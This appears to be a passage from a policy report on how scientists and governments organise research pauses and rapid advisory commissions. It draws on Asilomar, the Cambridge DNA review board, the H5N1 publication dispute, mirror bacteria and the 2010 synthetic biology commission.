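The cloning order added little to the rules that already kept federal money away from making embryos for research. Those rules left virtually no federal funding for research on how to clone people, according to *Legal and Policy Considerations*, a chapter of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's cloning report. The fertility clinics that might have tried cloning were mostly funded by their patients.

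An earlier ban on funding for in vitro fertilisation research had shown where this could lead. Federal rules allowed funding only after review by an Ethics Advisory Board. In 1980 the government let the board lapse, and since no other body could approve anything, the requirement became a ban without anybody having to defend it. The ban lasted until 1993. Cook-Deegan says that some moratoria are really "a ban I don't want to call a ban". The research continued in private centres, and in 1988 Congress's technology office concluded that the government had lost its most direct means of influencing infertility treatment.

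A funder can influence more research by setting conditions for whole institutions. In the 1980s an institution could receive federal funds for recombinant DNA work only if nobody there tried gene therapy on people before a special committee had reviewed it. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission called compliance excellent. It also saw an advantage in voluntary moratoria among scientists, which, unlike government restrictions, can rarely be challenged in US courts on constitutional grounds.

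The bird flu researchers made such a promise on 20 January 2012, while governments and journals were arguing over the two unpublished papers. Ron Fouchier, Yoshihiro Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop, for 60 days, any work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The group was small and included the scientists whose experiments had caused the alarm, so the main conditions of 1974 were present. But when the pause could end depended on governments, which had not yet decided what safeguards to require. The scientists kept extending it until January 2013, and even then those with American funding had to wait for new federal rules. Sixty days was unrealistic, though a longer pause might have attracted fewer signatures.

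The warning about mirror bacteria came much earlier in the technology's development. Many of the molecules in living things, such as proteins and DNA, can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses that normally kill bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues called for a broad discussion of the dangers. Two of the 38 signers estimated in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that such organisms could exist within 10 to 30 years. The signers included Craig Venter, whose institute made a bacterium with a synthetic genome in 2010, and some scientists who had spent years working toward mirror bacteria.

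The scientists wanted work on mirror bacteria to stop unless "compelling evidence" showed that the risks were acceptable, as some of them wrote in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, published in The Scientist. This reverses the usual burden of proof. A halt was also easier to ask for before anyone had a product, a patent or patients. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation had granted $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells.

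*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reviewed the first year of follow-up. The Institut Pasteur, the US National Academies and the University of Manchester were among those that held meetings or talks. Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Participants in a 2025 conference named after Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, was disappointed that no major scientific body had declared a moratorium by February 2026. Organisers planned a further international meeting in Singapore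 for autumn 2026.

One difficulty is deciding where the forbidden work begins. Almost nobody defends building a mirror organism, but scientists disagree about whether to build a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. It could help manufacturers make longer-lasting drugs, but would also be a large step toward a mirror cell. The signers believe that no one is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so complying has not yet required scientists to give up much. The restrictions will face their first serious test if a company wants to make the ribosome.

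### Before asking for a pause

A convener should start by listing who would have to stop work. If they are a modest number of laboratories that share a few funders, a public request may be enough, especially if the most important scientists sign it. If they include private clinics with paying customers, a ban on public funding alone mainly keeps the government from supporting the work. The convener then needs a law, or at least conditions attached to money that the clinics also want.

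Any scientist should be able to tell from the text of a pause whether it covers an experiment planned for the next day. The convener should show a draft to the people most eager to continue, because they will find the ambiguities fastest. Berg did something like this by accident when Cohen threatened to write his own letter.

The request also needs an end date and a body with the power to decide what happens then. The convener should say what follows if that body is late or no longer exists. For a rapid commission, the pause should end shortly after the report is due, so that officials have a little time to act on it. If the pause must be longer than about a year, rivals will probably become impatient, so the convener should ask for formal rules instead.

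Anyone planning a pause should also ask what people will learn by the end of it. The 1974 group's pause delayed some of the experiments that could have measured the danger, and it ended because containment had improved. A convener can exempt safe tests from the start. Fady's institute, for example, has listed low-risk experiments on mirror bacteria, including tests of whether the immune system would detect them, which researchers can do without making any.

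Even a good pause will not stop everyone. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, injected two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, with cells carrying recombinant DNA while his university's review committee was still considering a similar proposal. The committee rejected it the day after he finished. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. If a single breach would be catastrophic, as the mirror bacteria group fears, a convener cannot rely on punishing people afterward and has to control the materials and steps that lead up to it.

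## Choosing the members and letting the public in

Paul Berg chose the people who ended the recombinant DNA pause. According to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), he asked his fellow organisers and the heads of three working groups for names, listed about 150 scientists and asked the same people to comment on the list. He wanted outstanding researchers who could also influence policy in their own countries. These scientists understood the experiments and would have to work under the rules, but they also had the most to lose from strict rules.

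Anyone filling a rapid commission has to decide how many such people to include, which other fields and countries to draw on, whether an insider should chair it, and what to do about members who stand to gain.

### Who sat on the panels

| Body | Size | Chair | Specialists in the science | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference, 1975 | 153 | Paul Berg, molecular biologist | 133, nearly all molecular biologists | 16 journalists, 4 lawyers |
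| Cambridge review board, 1976 | 9 at first | City health commissioner, then a businessman | None | Doctor, nurse, engineer, nun, policy researcher, former city politicians |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1997 | 18 | Harold Shapiro, economist and university president | 2 geneticists or molecular biologists, neither of whom cloned animals | Physicians, lawyers, ethicists, a nurse, a psychologist, a biotechnology executive |
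| Presidential bioethics commission, 2010 | 13 | Amy Gutmann, political theorist and university president | 1 geneticist | Physicians, philosophers, lawyers, an engineer, a patient advocate |
| WHO genome editing committee, 2019 to 2021 | 18 | A South African judge and a former head of the US drug regulator | At least 6 biologists and geneticists | Lawyers, ethicists, physicians |

The two presidential commissions learned most of their science from witnesses, which suited their questions about what society should allow. The Asilomar group had four days to decide which precautions each type of experiment needed, and 18 ethicists and lawyers could not have done that.

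But a group of scientists can still lack the expertise it needs. Norton Zinder, who had signed Berg's letter, recalled that most early recombinant DNA researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and knew little about how to avoid infecting themselves. At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had handled germs that cause epidemics. Fredrickson reports that they sheepishly admitted having too little experience. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, felt that ecologists were missing.

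The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky thought the organisers could have found such people by asking health organisations for nominations, inviting papers openly and approaching environmental and workplace safety groups. He admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the discussion.

The four lawyers had more influence than their number suggests. One of them, Alexander Capron, who sat on the cloning commission 22 years after the meeting, describes what happened in an interview for the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025). He says that Maxine Singer and her husband Daniel, a lawyer who had organised the legal session, took him aside on the second day because the scientists were mostly discussing their research and the couple wanted him to shake things up. The next evening he told the scientists that they were making ethical judgments whenever they called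 a risk acceptable, and that they were "not competent" to weigh risks against benefits for society. The organisers wrote their proposal that night. A few outsiders can change a meeting if they have time on the programme and are free to speak bluntly.

Berg was an insider as chair, but he had already given up an experiment of his own, so colleagues could hardly accuse him of wanting to stop only theirs. An outside chair has fewer personal interests to explain to the public but must learn more about the field. About a third of the scientists at Asilomar came from abroad, which helped the rules spread, but the lawyers discussed only American law. A national panel can advise its own government without having to cover the laws of several countries.

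### Britain's Ashby working party

Britain had a recent reason to worry about laboratory safety. In March 1973 a technician caught smallpox at a London laboratory and passed it on, and two people died. After Berg's letter appeared in July 1974, the Medical Research Council effectively banned the experiments it listed. The Advisory Board for the Research Councils, which advised the government on science funding, asked a working party under Lord Ashby, a botanist, to assess the benefits and hazards of the new techniques. Fredrickson lists Sydney Brenner, one of Asilomar's organisers, as a member.

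The working party reported in January 1975, about six months after Berg's letter and a month before Asilomar. The education and science secretary, Fred Mulley, summarised its conclusions in a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1975):

- Scientists should continue to use the techniques, under rigorous safeguards, because the benefits might be great.
- Laboratories needed an agreed code of practice, a central advisory service and training facilities.
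- A system of control by law would be unreasonably difficult to introduce.

The government published the report to give the public time to consider it, but most comments came from scientific bodies, which generally agreed with it. Dixon (1975) called the media reaction "remarkably restrained" in *Tailored genes*, a Spectator column, and suggested that a country worried about money did not want to worry about science too. Inviting comments on a finished report is a weak way to involve the public, since most people who reply already follow the subject.

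The working party answered the question of whether the research should continue, but not exactly how. In August 1975 Mulley set up another working party, under the head of the Public Health Laboratory Service, to draft the code, and promised to consult employers and trade unions. He asked scientists to avoid the most hazardous work until it reported a year later. Hansard (1976) records that in December 1976 ministers named the first members of a standing Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which included trade unionists and representatives of the public. The first answer had taken six months, and the arrangements for acting on it took almost two more years. The Americans had a similar experience after Asilomar.

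### The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts

NIH's first advisory committee consisted of biomedical researchers, and the activist group Science for the People attacked both its membership and its draft rules. NIH therefore revived a dormant committee that advised its director and gave it 20 members, according to Peterson. Only four were scientists familiar with molecular biology, and one of those, Robert Sinsheimer, was a well-known critic of the research. The others included two college students, two ethicists, a judge and a former presidential adviser on consumer affairs. The committee reviewed the draft rules in February 1976 at a public meeting where anyone could comment. NIH later merged the two committees and reserved a third of the seats for non-scientists.

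The city of Cambridge went much further. In June 1976 a Boston weekly reported that Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest level of physical containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a hearing for 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a recording of the hearings, he tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, himself included, were laypeople. On 7 July, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

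Sullivan explained his choices in a letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976). He decided against combining supporters, opponents and neutral residents, because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also decided against a panel of biologists, because biologists were the people who disagreed, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, a report in the Harvard student newspaper, lists the people he chose instead:

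- the city's health commissioner, as chairman
- a physician who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a structural engineer
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Krimsky, who worked on urban and environmental policy at Tufts University

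None of them did biological research, but most already had some part in public life, so they were not quite ordinary residents. Sullivan also made the health commissioner chairman, which was odd because the board's job was to advise the commissioner. By the time the board reported, the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, was chairman, and a newspaper counted eight members.

The council wanted to know whether P3 work might harm the city's public health. The board could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval, ask for the universities' laboratory plans and question their safety committees. According to Cambridge Day, it worked like a jury, meeting twice a week for four months and hearing arguments from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. Meanwhile, scientists set up counters in the street and showed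 council representatives around their laboratories.

The board had two months but took more than four, and its report is dated 21 December 1976. The council extended the halt to match. Members agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra conditions. On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9 to 0 to make almost all of them law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) included these:

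- Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria and plasmids weakened to at least EK2.
- Laboratories had to train all staff, test the new organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to detect whether their bacteria were living in workers' intestines.
- Each university's safety committee had to include a technician and a resident with no ties to the institution.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and could inspect laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.
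- Nobody could do experiments in the city that needed more protection than P3 with EK2.

Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, admired its "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, although he thought the new conditions would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. Vellucci voted for the research without the 100 per cent guarantee of safety he had demanded.

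Hayes said that the residents took their precautions from other groups' reports, and that the EK2 rule came from a University of Michigan study. They also had the NIH guidelines as a starting point. A lay panel is probably much better at reviewing expert rules than at writing the first version, so it belongs in the second stage of a rapid response. The residents' review meant a halt of about seven months. This had little effect on Harvard, whose laboratory would not be ready until May or June, but MIT already had some P3 laboratories waiting.

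### What Asilomar left off the agenda

Before the Cambridge board existed, Science for the People had asked for something like it. In an open letter to the Asilomar conference, the group said molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and it wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. It compared the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarettes. Participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

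One of the group's best-known members, the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, was not there to argue the point. Berg had invited him, but only after another scientist gave up a place, according to the Science History Institute. It says Beckwith did not want to be the only person arguing for a complete stop. Peterson says Beckwith was unable to attend, and that the organisers turned down the younger colleague he suggested because they wanted senior scientists.

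According to the historian Matthew Cobb, David Baltimore announced on the first morning that the Asilomar meeting would not cover medical uses, commercial uses or biological weapons. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that by treating genetic engineering as a problem of laboratory containment, scientists made a political question look like a technical one that they could settle themselves. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) lists J. Benjamin Hurlbut among the scholars who have criticised the conference for leaving out wider moral and social questions. In 2015 Hurlbut, Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and a colleague warned against using Asilomar as a model for governing gene editing. They objected that the public gets to join in only after experts have decided what the questions are.

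Berg replied decades later that the choice had been deliberate. The meeting was short, he said, and it was too early to discuss speculative, distant uses, while the possible danger to public health was urgent. Cobb criticizes the narrow agenda but doubts that the scientists would have said anything useful about ethics, because they had no training in it.

Berg is right that a broader meeting would probably have failed. The participants barely agreed about containment, and they could not have settled human genetic engineering as well. His argument is weaker on weapons. The Soviet Union, which sent five scientists to Asilomar, had recently started a secret programme to use the new biology in weapons. The conference could not have discovered this, and a treaty banning biological weapons took effect a month later, so there was some reason to leave the subject to diplomats. The organisers' real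 mistake was that they did not ask diplomats, or anyone else, to take it up. A panel that excludes a serious question should name someone to answer it.

France tried to do this in 1974 by creating separate committees for ethics and safety. But Fredrickson's list of the ethics committee includes François Jacob, Jacques Monod and other leading biologists, so scientists in the field were still helping to judge the ethical questions.

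### Patents and conflicts of interest

The commercial uses that Baltimore excluded were closer than most participants knew. In November 1974 Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed. Both had signed the call for a pause, and both spoke at Asilomar. Berg learned of the application before the conference and was furious, according to the Science History Institute. Cobb calls the application a "time bomb", because a newspaper story about it could have persuaded the public that the scientists were meeting to protect their profits. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control how people used the technique, but Yi finds little evidence that it did. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

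Nobody had told the other participants about the patent, so they could not take it into account. That doesn't show that the patent changed the rules. Cohen voted against the final statement, and a slower, stricter system would have done little to help Boyer.

When the National Academy of Sciences published the conference's summary, it assured readers that it had chosen the committee for scholarly competence and a balance of disciplines. Since 1997, federal law has required the Academy to publish the names and short biographies of proposed members and let the public comment, before the appointments or, if necessary, just after them. Nobody with a relevant conflict of interest may serve unless the Academy discloses the conflict and decides that it is unavoidable. A different law forbids members of federal commissions to take part in matters that affect their own finances unless an official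 grants a waiver.

Under these rules, a geneticist who owns shares in an embryo editing company has a conflict of interest, but one who thinks embryo editing is wrong has a point of view, which is usually balanced by appointing someone who disagrees. The distinction is useful, but it misses some pressures. A scientist whose career depends on a technique may care more about the outcome than a small shareholder does.

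Disclosure also depends on somebody checking. Krimsky and a co-author found that six of the 20 members of the committee that wrote the Academies' 2016 study of genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that the report did not disclose. The UN's scientific panel on AI has since had a dispute over conflicts of interest.

For a rapid commission, the exception for unavoidable conflicts matters most, because when only a few dozen people understand a new technique, most of them will have a stake in it. A convener can hear them as witnesses, or appoint one or two as members and put their interests on the public record. The convener should not make one of them chair unless that person, like Berg, has visibly given something up.

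### Signs of a poor roster

Dissent is a warning sign when anyone could have predicted it from the members' jobs. If every researcher votes to continue and every critic votes to stop, the result only reflects whom the convener invited. Other dissent need not be a bad sign. At Asilomar, Andrew Lewis of NIH was the only member of the virus group to insist on safer viruses and bacteria before most of the experiments resumed, and a day later the whole group moved towards his position.

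Recusals can cause problems earlier. If several members have to leave the room for the main question, the rest may be too few, or know too little, to answer it. The convener can check for this by asking each candidate about patents, shares, grants and consulting before announcing any names.

The last sign is that critics can dismiss a report without reading it. People who distrusted Asilomar could object to the guest list. Wald lost the argument in Cambridge but had no such complaint about the board that ruled against him.

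## Judging evidence that is incomplete or secret: the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Even a well-chosen panel may have to give advice before it can see all the evidence. The US biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, began its bird flu review with two unpublished manuscripts and ended it with a secret briefing whose sources members could not check. The government announced the board's advice to withhold key details on 20 December 2011. The board voted in favour of publication on 30 March 2012.

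### Five and a half weeks with two manuscripts

Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who served on the board, writes in *H5N1* (2014) that the White House's national security staff saw the papers and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice. Couriers began delivering copies to eight members on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the board soon joined the review. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the work took five and a half weeks, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls.

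The members had to weigh how bad a pandemic could be, how likely it was that somebody would misuse the papers, and how much public health would gain from them. They had the best evidence on how bad a pandemic could be. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, although that figure leaves out anyone who was never sick enough to see a doctor. To judge the risk of misuse, they had to guess at the intentions and skills of unknown people, as they admitted in a January article in *Science* explaining their advice. The article also appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They still concluded that the possible harm was "of unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefits of publishing in full.

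According to Keim, the acting chair, members voted unanimously in November against full publication but split over what to recommend instead. The winning proposal, to publish only the conclusions, depended on the government passing the details to health officials and researchers who needed them, and no system for doing that existed. *Science*, which had Ron Fouchier's paper, agreed to cut it only if the government produced a written plan for sharing the rest.

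### Geneva disagrees

WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. It asked them for practical answers on who should see the findings and where the altered viruses should be kept, and told them not to debate the wider issues. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and heard from the researchers.

The group preferred full publication on public health grounds, but only after WHO and others had explained the research to the public and reviewed its safety. It rejected the American plan for these two papers because nobody could quickly build a system for sharing the details confidentially across many countries, and knowledgeable scientists could probably work out what was missing. WHO was also worried about a 2011 agreement among its members that countries would share flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of research on them. It had warned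 in December that the new studies must not undermine that agreement.

The Geneva group included people directly involved in the research or its publication, so it was not neutral. Its narrow task also kept it from examining terrorism as closely as the American board had been asked to. Its conclusion therefore does little to refute the board's fear of misuse, but its criticism of the sharing plan was correct.

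On 29 February Fouchier said publicly that his virus was less lethal than most people had thought, and officials said they would ask the board to look at the new and clarified data, according to CIDRAP News' *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012).

### The second vote

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Its members considered revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the viruses circulating in nature, and a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Yoshihiro Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The board published the reasons of both sides in the split vote.

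| Point in dispute | Twelve members | Six members |
|---|---|---|
| Could somebody soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | Probably not, because the virus did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, because it spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as its natural parent |
| Would the data help public health? | Yes, in tracking the virus and planning vaccine stockpiles | Perhaps, but not soon, and they might distract from more important natural mutations |
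| Would secrecy harm cooperation between countries? | Yes, it could jeopardise preparations for a pandemic | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publishing would take time |

Officials accepted the advice on 20 April, 191 days after the first packages went out. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### What had changed

The new information showed that Fouchier's virus killed ferrets only when researchers gave them very large doses directly, and not, as many people had believed, when they caught it through the air. Thomas Inglesby, who ran a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, testified that natural H5N1 kills ferrets in the same way, so the result was no evidence that the altered virus would be milder in people (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*,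 2012). The unpublished field data made the benefits look larger, because they suggested that people tracking the virus could use the findings.

The other changes were administrative and political. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) that officials had found they "couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency was willing to take it on. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that American policy since 1985 had allowed basic research to be either openly published or classified, with nothing in between unless the government invoked export controls. The government could hardly classify work that scientists had already done in ordinary laboratories. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who thought nobody should have funded the research, also thought the reversal was a practical decision. He told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity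 Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. At the end of the meeting's first day, the government also issued a policy for reviewing such research at an earlier stage.

The board could have discovered the sharing problem in November by asking the health department which office would run the system. That question required no secret or unpublished evidence, and the answer would have ruled out the board's main recommendation.

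### Evidence from interested parties

Nearly everything the board knew came from the researchers or the government. In March the main speakers were Fouchier, Kawaoka and a third scientist who had worked with both groups. Keim admitted to the Senate that the witness list was biased, but he thought experienced scientists could allow for the bias. Fouchier alone had faced more than two hours of questions.

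Kathleen Vogel of Cornell University argues in *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* (International Security, 2014) that the board concentrated on the manuscripts. Members did not visit the laboratories or interview at length the researchers who had spent several years on the work. They therefore could not judge how much unwritten skill it took, which matters a great deal in assessing whether a terrorist could repeat it.

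Vogel also found that important intelligence analysts had not seen the manuscripts during the first review, and that the board involved the intelligence agencies only after giving its first advice. In March, officials from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center briefed the members at the "secret" level, but told them that the supporting evidence was classified too highly for them to see. According to Keim, the briefers were confident that publication would add little risk and that withholding the papers would have serious political consequences. He said the members "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith" and that it greatly affected their decisions. The majority's published findings did not explain how much weight they gave the assessment.

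### The complaint about the March meeting

Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official whose office supported the board, that the agenda "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials had wanted a way out of a difficult situation rather than a careful weighing of risks and benefits, though he did not allege a sinister motive.

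The letter leaked the next day. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), from a news service that Osterholm's own centre publishes, gives his main objections:

- No disinterested expert told the board how easily people with modest skills and equipment could repeat the work.
- Nobody from the front line of tracking and controlling H5N1 addressed the claim that the data would help them.
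- The security briefing was incomplete, and ignored the danger that irresponsible scientists might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

He added that Fouchier had told the meeting about another result, not in the manuscript, that would raise the same questions.

Patterson's reply was dated 25 April. "There was no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee," she wrote, according to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her other points. She said the board's task was to judge the revised papers, and that its own members were the impartial experts. She also said that officials from WHO and the US agriculture department had covered the tracking of the virus, and that many members had called the security briefing thorough. According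 to Patterson, she had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and found no reply from Osterholm. He said he had tried to get certain flu experts invited, but she said NIH had received no names from him.

None of this proves that anyone rigged the meeting. Osterholm had a chance to object to the agenda beforehand, and Keim, who agreed that the witnesses were biased, defended the result. But if three members had voted the other way, the vote on Fouchier's paper would have been tied, so the choice of speakers could have mattered. NIH had also paid for both studies, and its staff planned the meeting where the board would judge them. Anthony Fauci, the head of the institute that had funded the work, was a non-voting member of the board.

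Ehrlich, who also voted against publishing Fouchier's full paper, later proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission. It would have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings and have access to security information. Agencies that had funded the research under review would have only a limited part in the discussion, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. The commission would still depend on the authors and the intelligence agencies for information.

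### Was the first advice a mistake?

The decision to wait was reasonable because the journals could not take back the papers once people had read them. The harm from waiting depended on how soon health officials could use the data. The Geneva group considered the need urgent, but Inglesby doubted that the systems for tracking bird flu could make much use of the data in the short term. If he was right, the delay of about six months did little harm.

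The board was wrong to propose a permanent arrangement for the papers when it knew enough only to recommend a delay, and wrong to give the same advice on both. In January it wrote that only one of the recent experiments had kept the virus highly lethal, and in April Keim described Kawaoka's approach as the safer of the two. Separate recommendations in December would have made the later split easier to understand.

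Secrecy also made the reversal look worse. Ehrlich writes that outsiders who had not read the manuscripts made false assumptions and that some leaks were inaccurate, but that board members could not correct either without breaking their promise of confidentiality. The public could not tell how much of the reversal was due to new facts.

### How to give provisional advice

A panel can avoid much of this trouble by writing down, at the start, what it would take to change its mind. The board's November advice might have looked like this, with the confidence levels and the date as illustrations:

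- The journals should hold the details of both papers until the board meets again on 1 March.
- Members are highly confident that a pandemic of a lethal, easily spread H5N1 would be a catastrophe. They have low confidence that anyone could create one using these papers.
- The advice would change if the altered viruses proved much less lethal than natural H5N1, if health agencies showed that they could use the data within a year, or if no agency could share the details securely.
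- The vote against immediate full publication was unanimous. The vote on a cut version was split, and the minority's reasons follow.

By the end of March, the attempt to share the details securely had failed and members were debating the other two conditions. Under a published plan, the next step would have been a second vote.

The board did some of this in March. It recorded the votes, printed the minority's reasons and warned that a new review would be needed before adding any information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and easily spread. But it did not say how sure the majority was or set a date for looking again, which it could easily have done.

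The convener should get a few members cleared to see the material behind a classified briefing, so they can tell the others whether the summary is fair. The chair can also take a trial vote before and after the briefing, and publish both counts if the agencies allow it. Readers would then know how far the advice depends on evidence they cannot see.

The convener should ask every member in writing to name a witness. Such a request would have settled the dispute between Osterholm and Patterson. At least one witness should have no stake in the answer. This matters just as much when a company holds the evidence, as is often the case with AI, because the people who know the most will usually want a particular result.

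## Writing recommendations that can be acted on: the synthetic genome review of 2010

The bird flu board's first advice failed partly because no agency would run the sharing system that the advice depended on. A year earlier, the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues had a milder version of the same problem. It answered President Obama's question about the synthetic genome with 18 recommendations, many of which did not say clearly who should do what.

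### A question about benefits

Obama wrote to the commission's chair, Amy Gutmann, on 20 May 2010, the day the J. Craig Venter Institute announced its bacterial cell. He asked for a study of the cell and of later advances in synthetic biology, which uses engineering methods to build new biological systems and organisms (White House, 2010). He gave the commission six months, told it to consult scientists, doctors, faith communities, businesses and non-profit groups, and named his science adviser, John Holdren, as its contact.

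Clinton had asked in 1997 how to prevent abuse of cloning. Obama asked what the federal government should do "to ensure that America reaps the benefits" while setting ethical boundaries and minimising risks. Obama's wording implied that the research would continue. The commission could still have proposed a moratorium, but it would have had to argue against that premise.

The commission met in Washington in July, Philadelphia in September and Atlanta in November, and heard more than thirty invited speakers. The first meeting began seven weeks after Obama's letter and the last ended three days before the deadline. In Atlanta the members discussed 19 draft recommendations in public. Eric Hoffman, a campaigner at Friends of the Earth, criticised the drafts in the group's *The President’s Bioethics Commission Misses the Mark on Synthetic Biology* (2010) but praised the open process. The commission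 had not yet posted the text, so critics typed it out from the webcast. They had about four weeks to comment before the report came out on 16 December.

### Prudent vigilance

The commission based its advice on five principles for judging any new technology:

- **Public beneficence:** seek the most public benefit and the least public harm.
- **Responsible stewardship:** protect the environment and people who cannot speak for themselves, such as future generations.
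- **Intellectual freedom and responsibility:** let scientists explore, expect them to answer for the results, and regulate only as much as necessary.
- **Democratic deliberation:** debate in public, give reasons people can follow, and be ready to change decisions.
- **Justice and fairness:** share the benefits and burdens fairly, within countries and between them.

Gutmann (2011) explained in *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology* that earlier bioethics bodies had stated their principles only after years of work. Her commission wrote its principles and advice together so that readers could see which values lay behind each proposal.

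The commission derived prudent vigilance from the principle of stewardship and defined it as setting up processes to assess likely benefits, safety and security "both before and after projects are undertaken". Officials would keep assessing a technology as it spread and could limit its use when necessary. They would not have to answer every safety question before a project began.

The commission placed prudent vigilance between two other principles. Under the precautionary principle, people who want to do something that might cause harm must first show that it is safe. Under what some writers call the proactionary principle, a technology counts as safe until someone shows otherwise, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to slow it down. In Akst's *Q&A*, an interview for The Scientist, Gutmann described prudent vigilance as the "Aristotelian mean" between the two.

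The commission rejected a moratorium because it thought synthetic biology was largely an extension of genetic engineering, existing agencies could monitor it, and broad restrictions might stop scientists from developing safeguards. As an example of such a restriction, it cited a 2004 law against making the smallpox virus. Congress had defined the virus so broadly that a strict reading might have outlawed making the smallpox vaccine.

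The commission also had reasons to want some oversight of scientists. Nobody could reliably predict what a cell would do from its gene sequence, and an organism might evolve after release. Engineers and amateurs were entering the field without the safety training biologists get. The commission was not yet worried that amateurs would build new organisms, since the Venter team had needed nearly 15 years and about $40 million.

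Unlike the two rival principles, prudent vigilance does not assign the burden of proof. It calls for officials to keep checking but does not specify what they should do when evidence is missing, as it usually is with a new organism.

### The 18 recommendations by type

The commission grouped its recommendations by principle, which separated similar tasks. Studies of risk, for instance, appear under three of the five principles. The table groups the recommendations by task and keeps the commission's numbering. The commission set only one deadline, of 18 months, which ended in June 2012.

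| Type | Recommendations | Gave a federal body the job | Set a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate agencies | 1 review public funding; 2 keep judging proposals by peer review; 3 check that scientists can share results; 4 create one coordinated approach; 8 talk with other governments | All five | 1, 3 |
| Study risk | 5 find gaps in risk assessment; 6 study whether organisms can multiply in nature; 11 evaluate research oversight; 12 assess safety and security; 17 and 18 check that risks fall fairly | All six | 5, 11, 12, 17 |
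| Educate | 9 train researchers in ethics; 16 teach the public | Both | 9 |
| Engage the public | 10 revisit moral objections; 14 keep exchanging views; 15 use accurate language and check facts | None | None |
| Change a rule | 7 assess risk before outdoor release; 13 consider mandatory controls | None | None |

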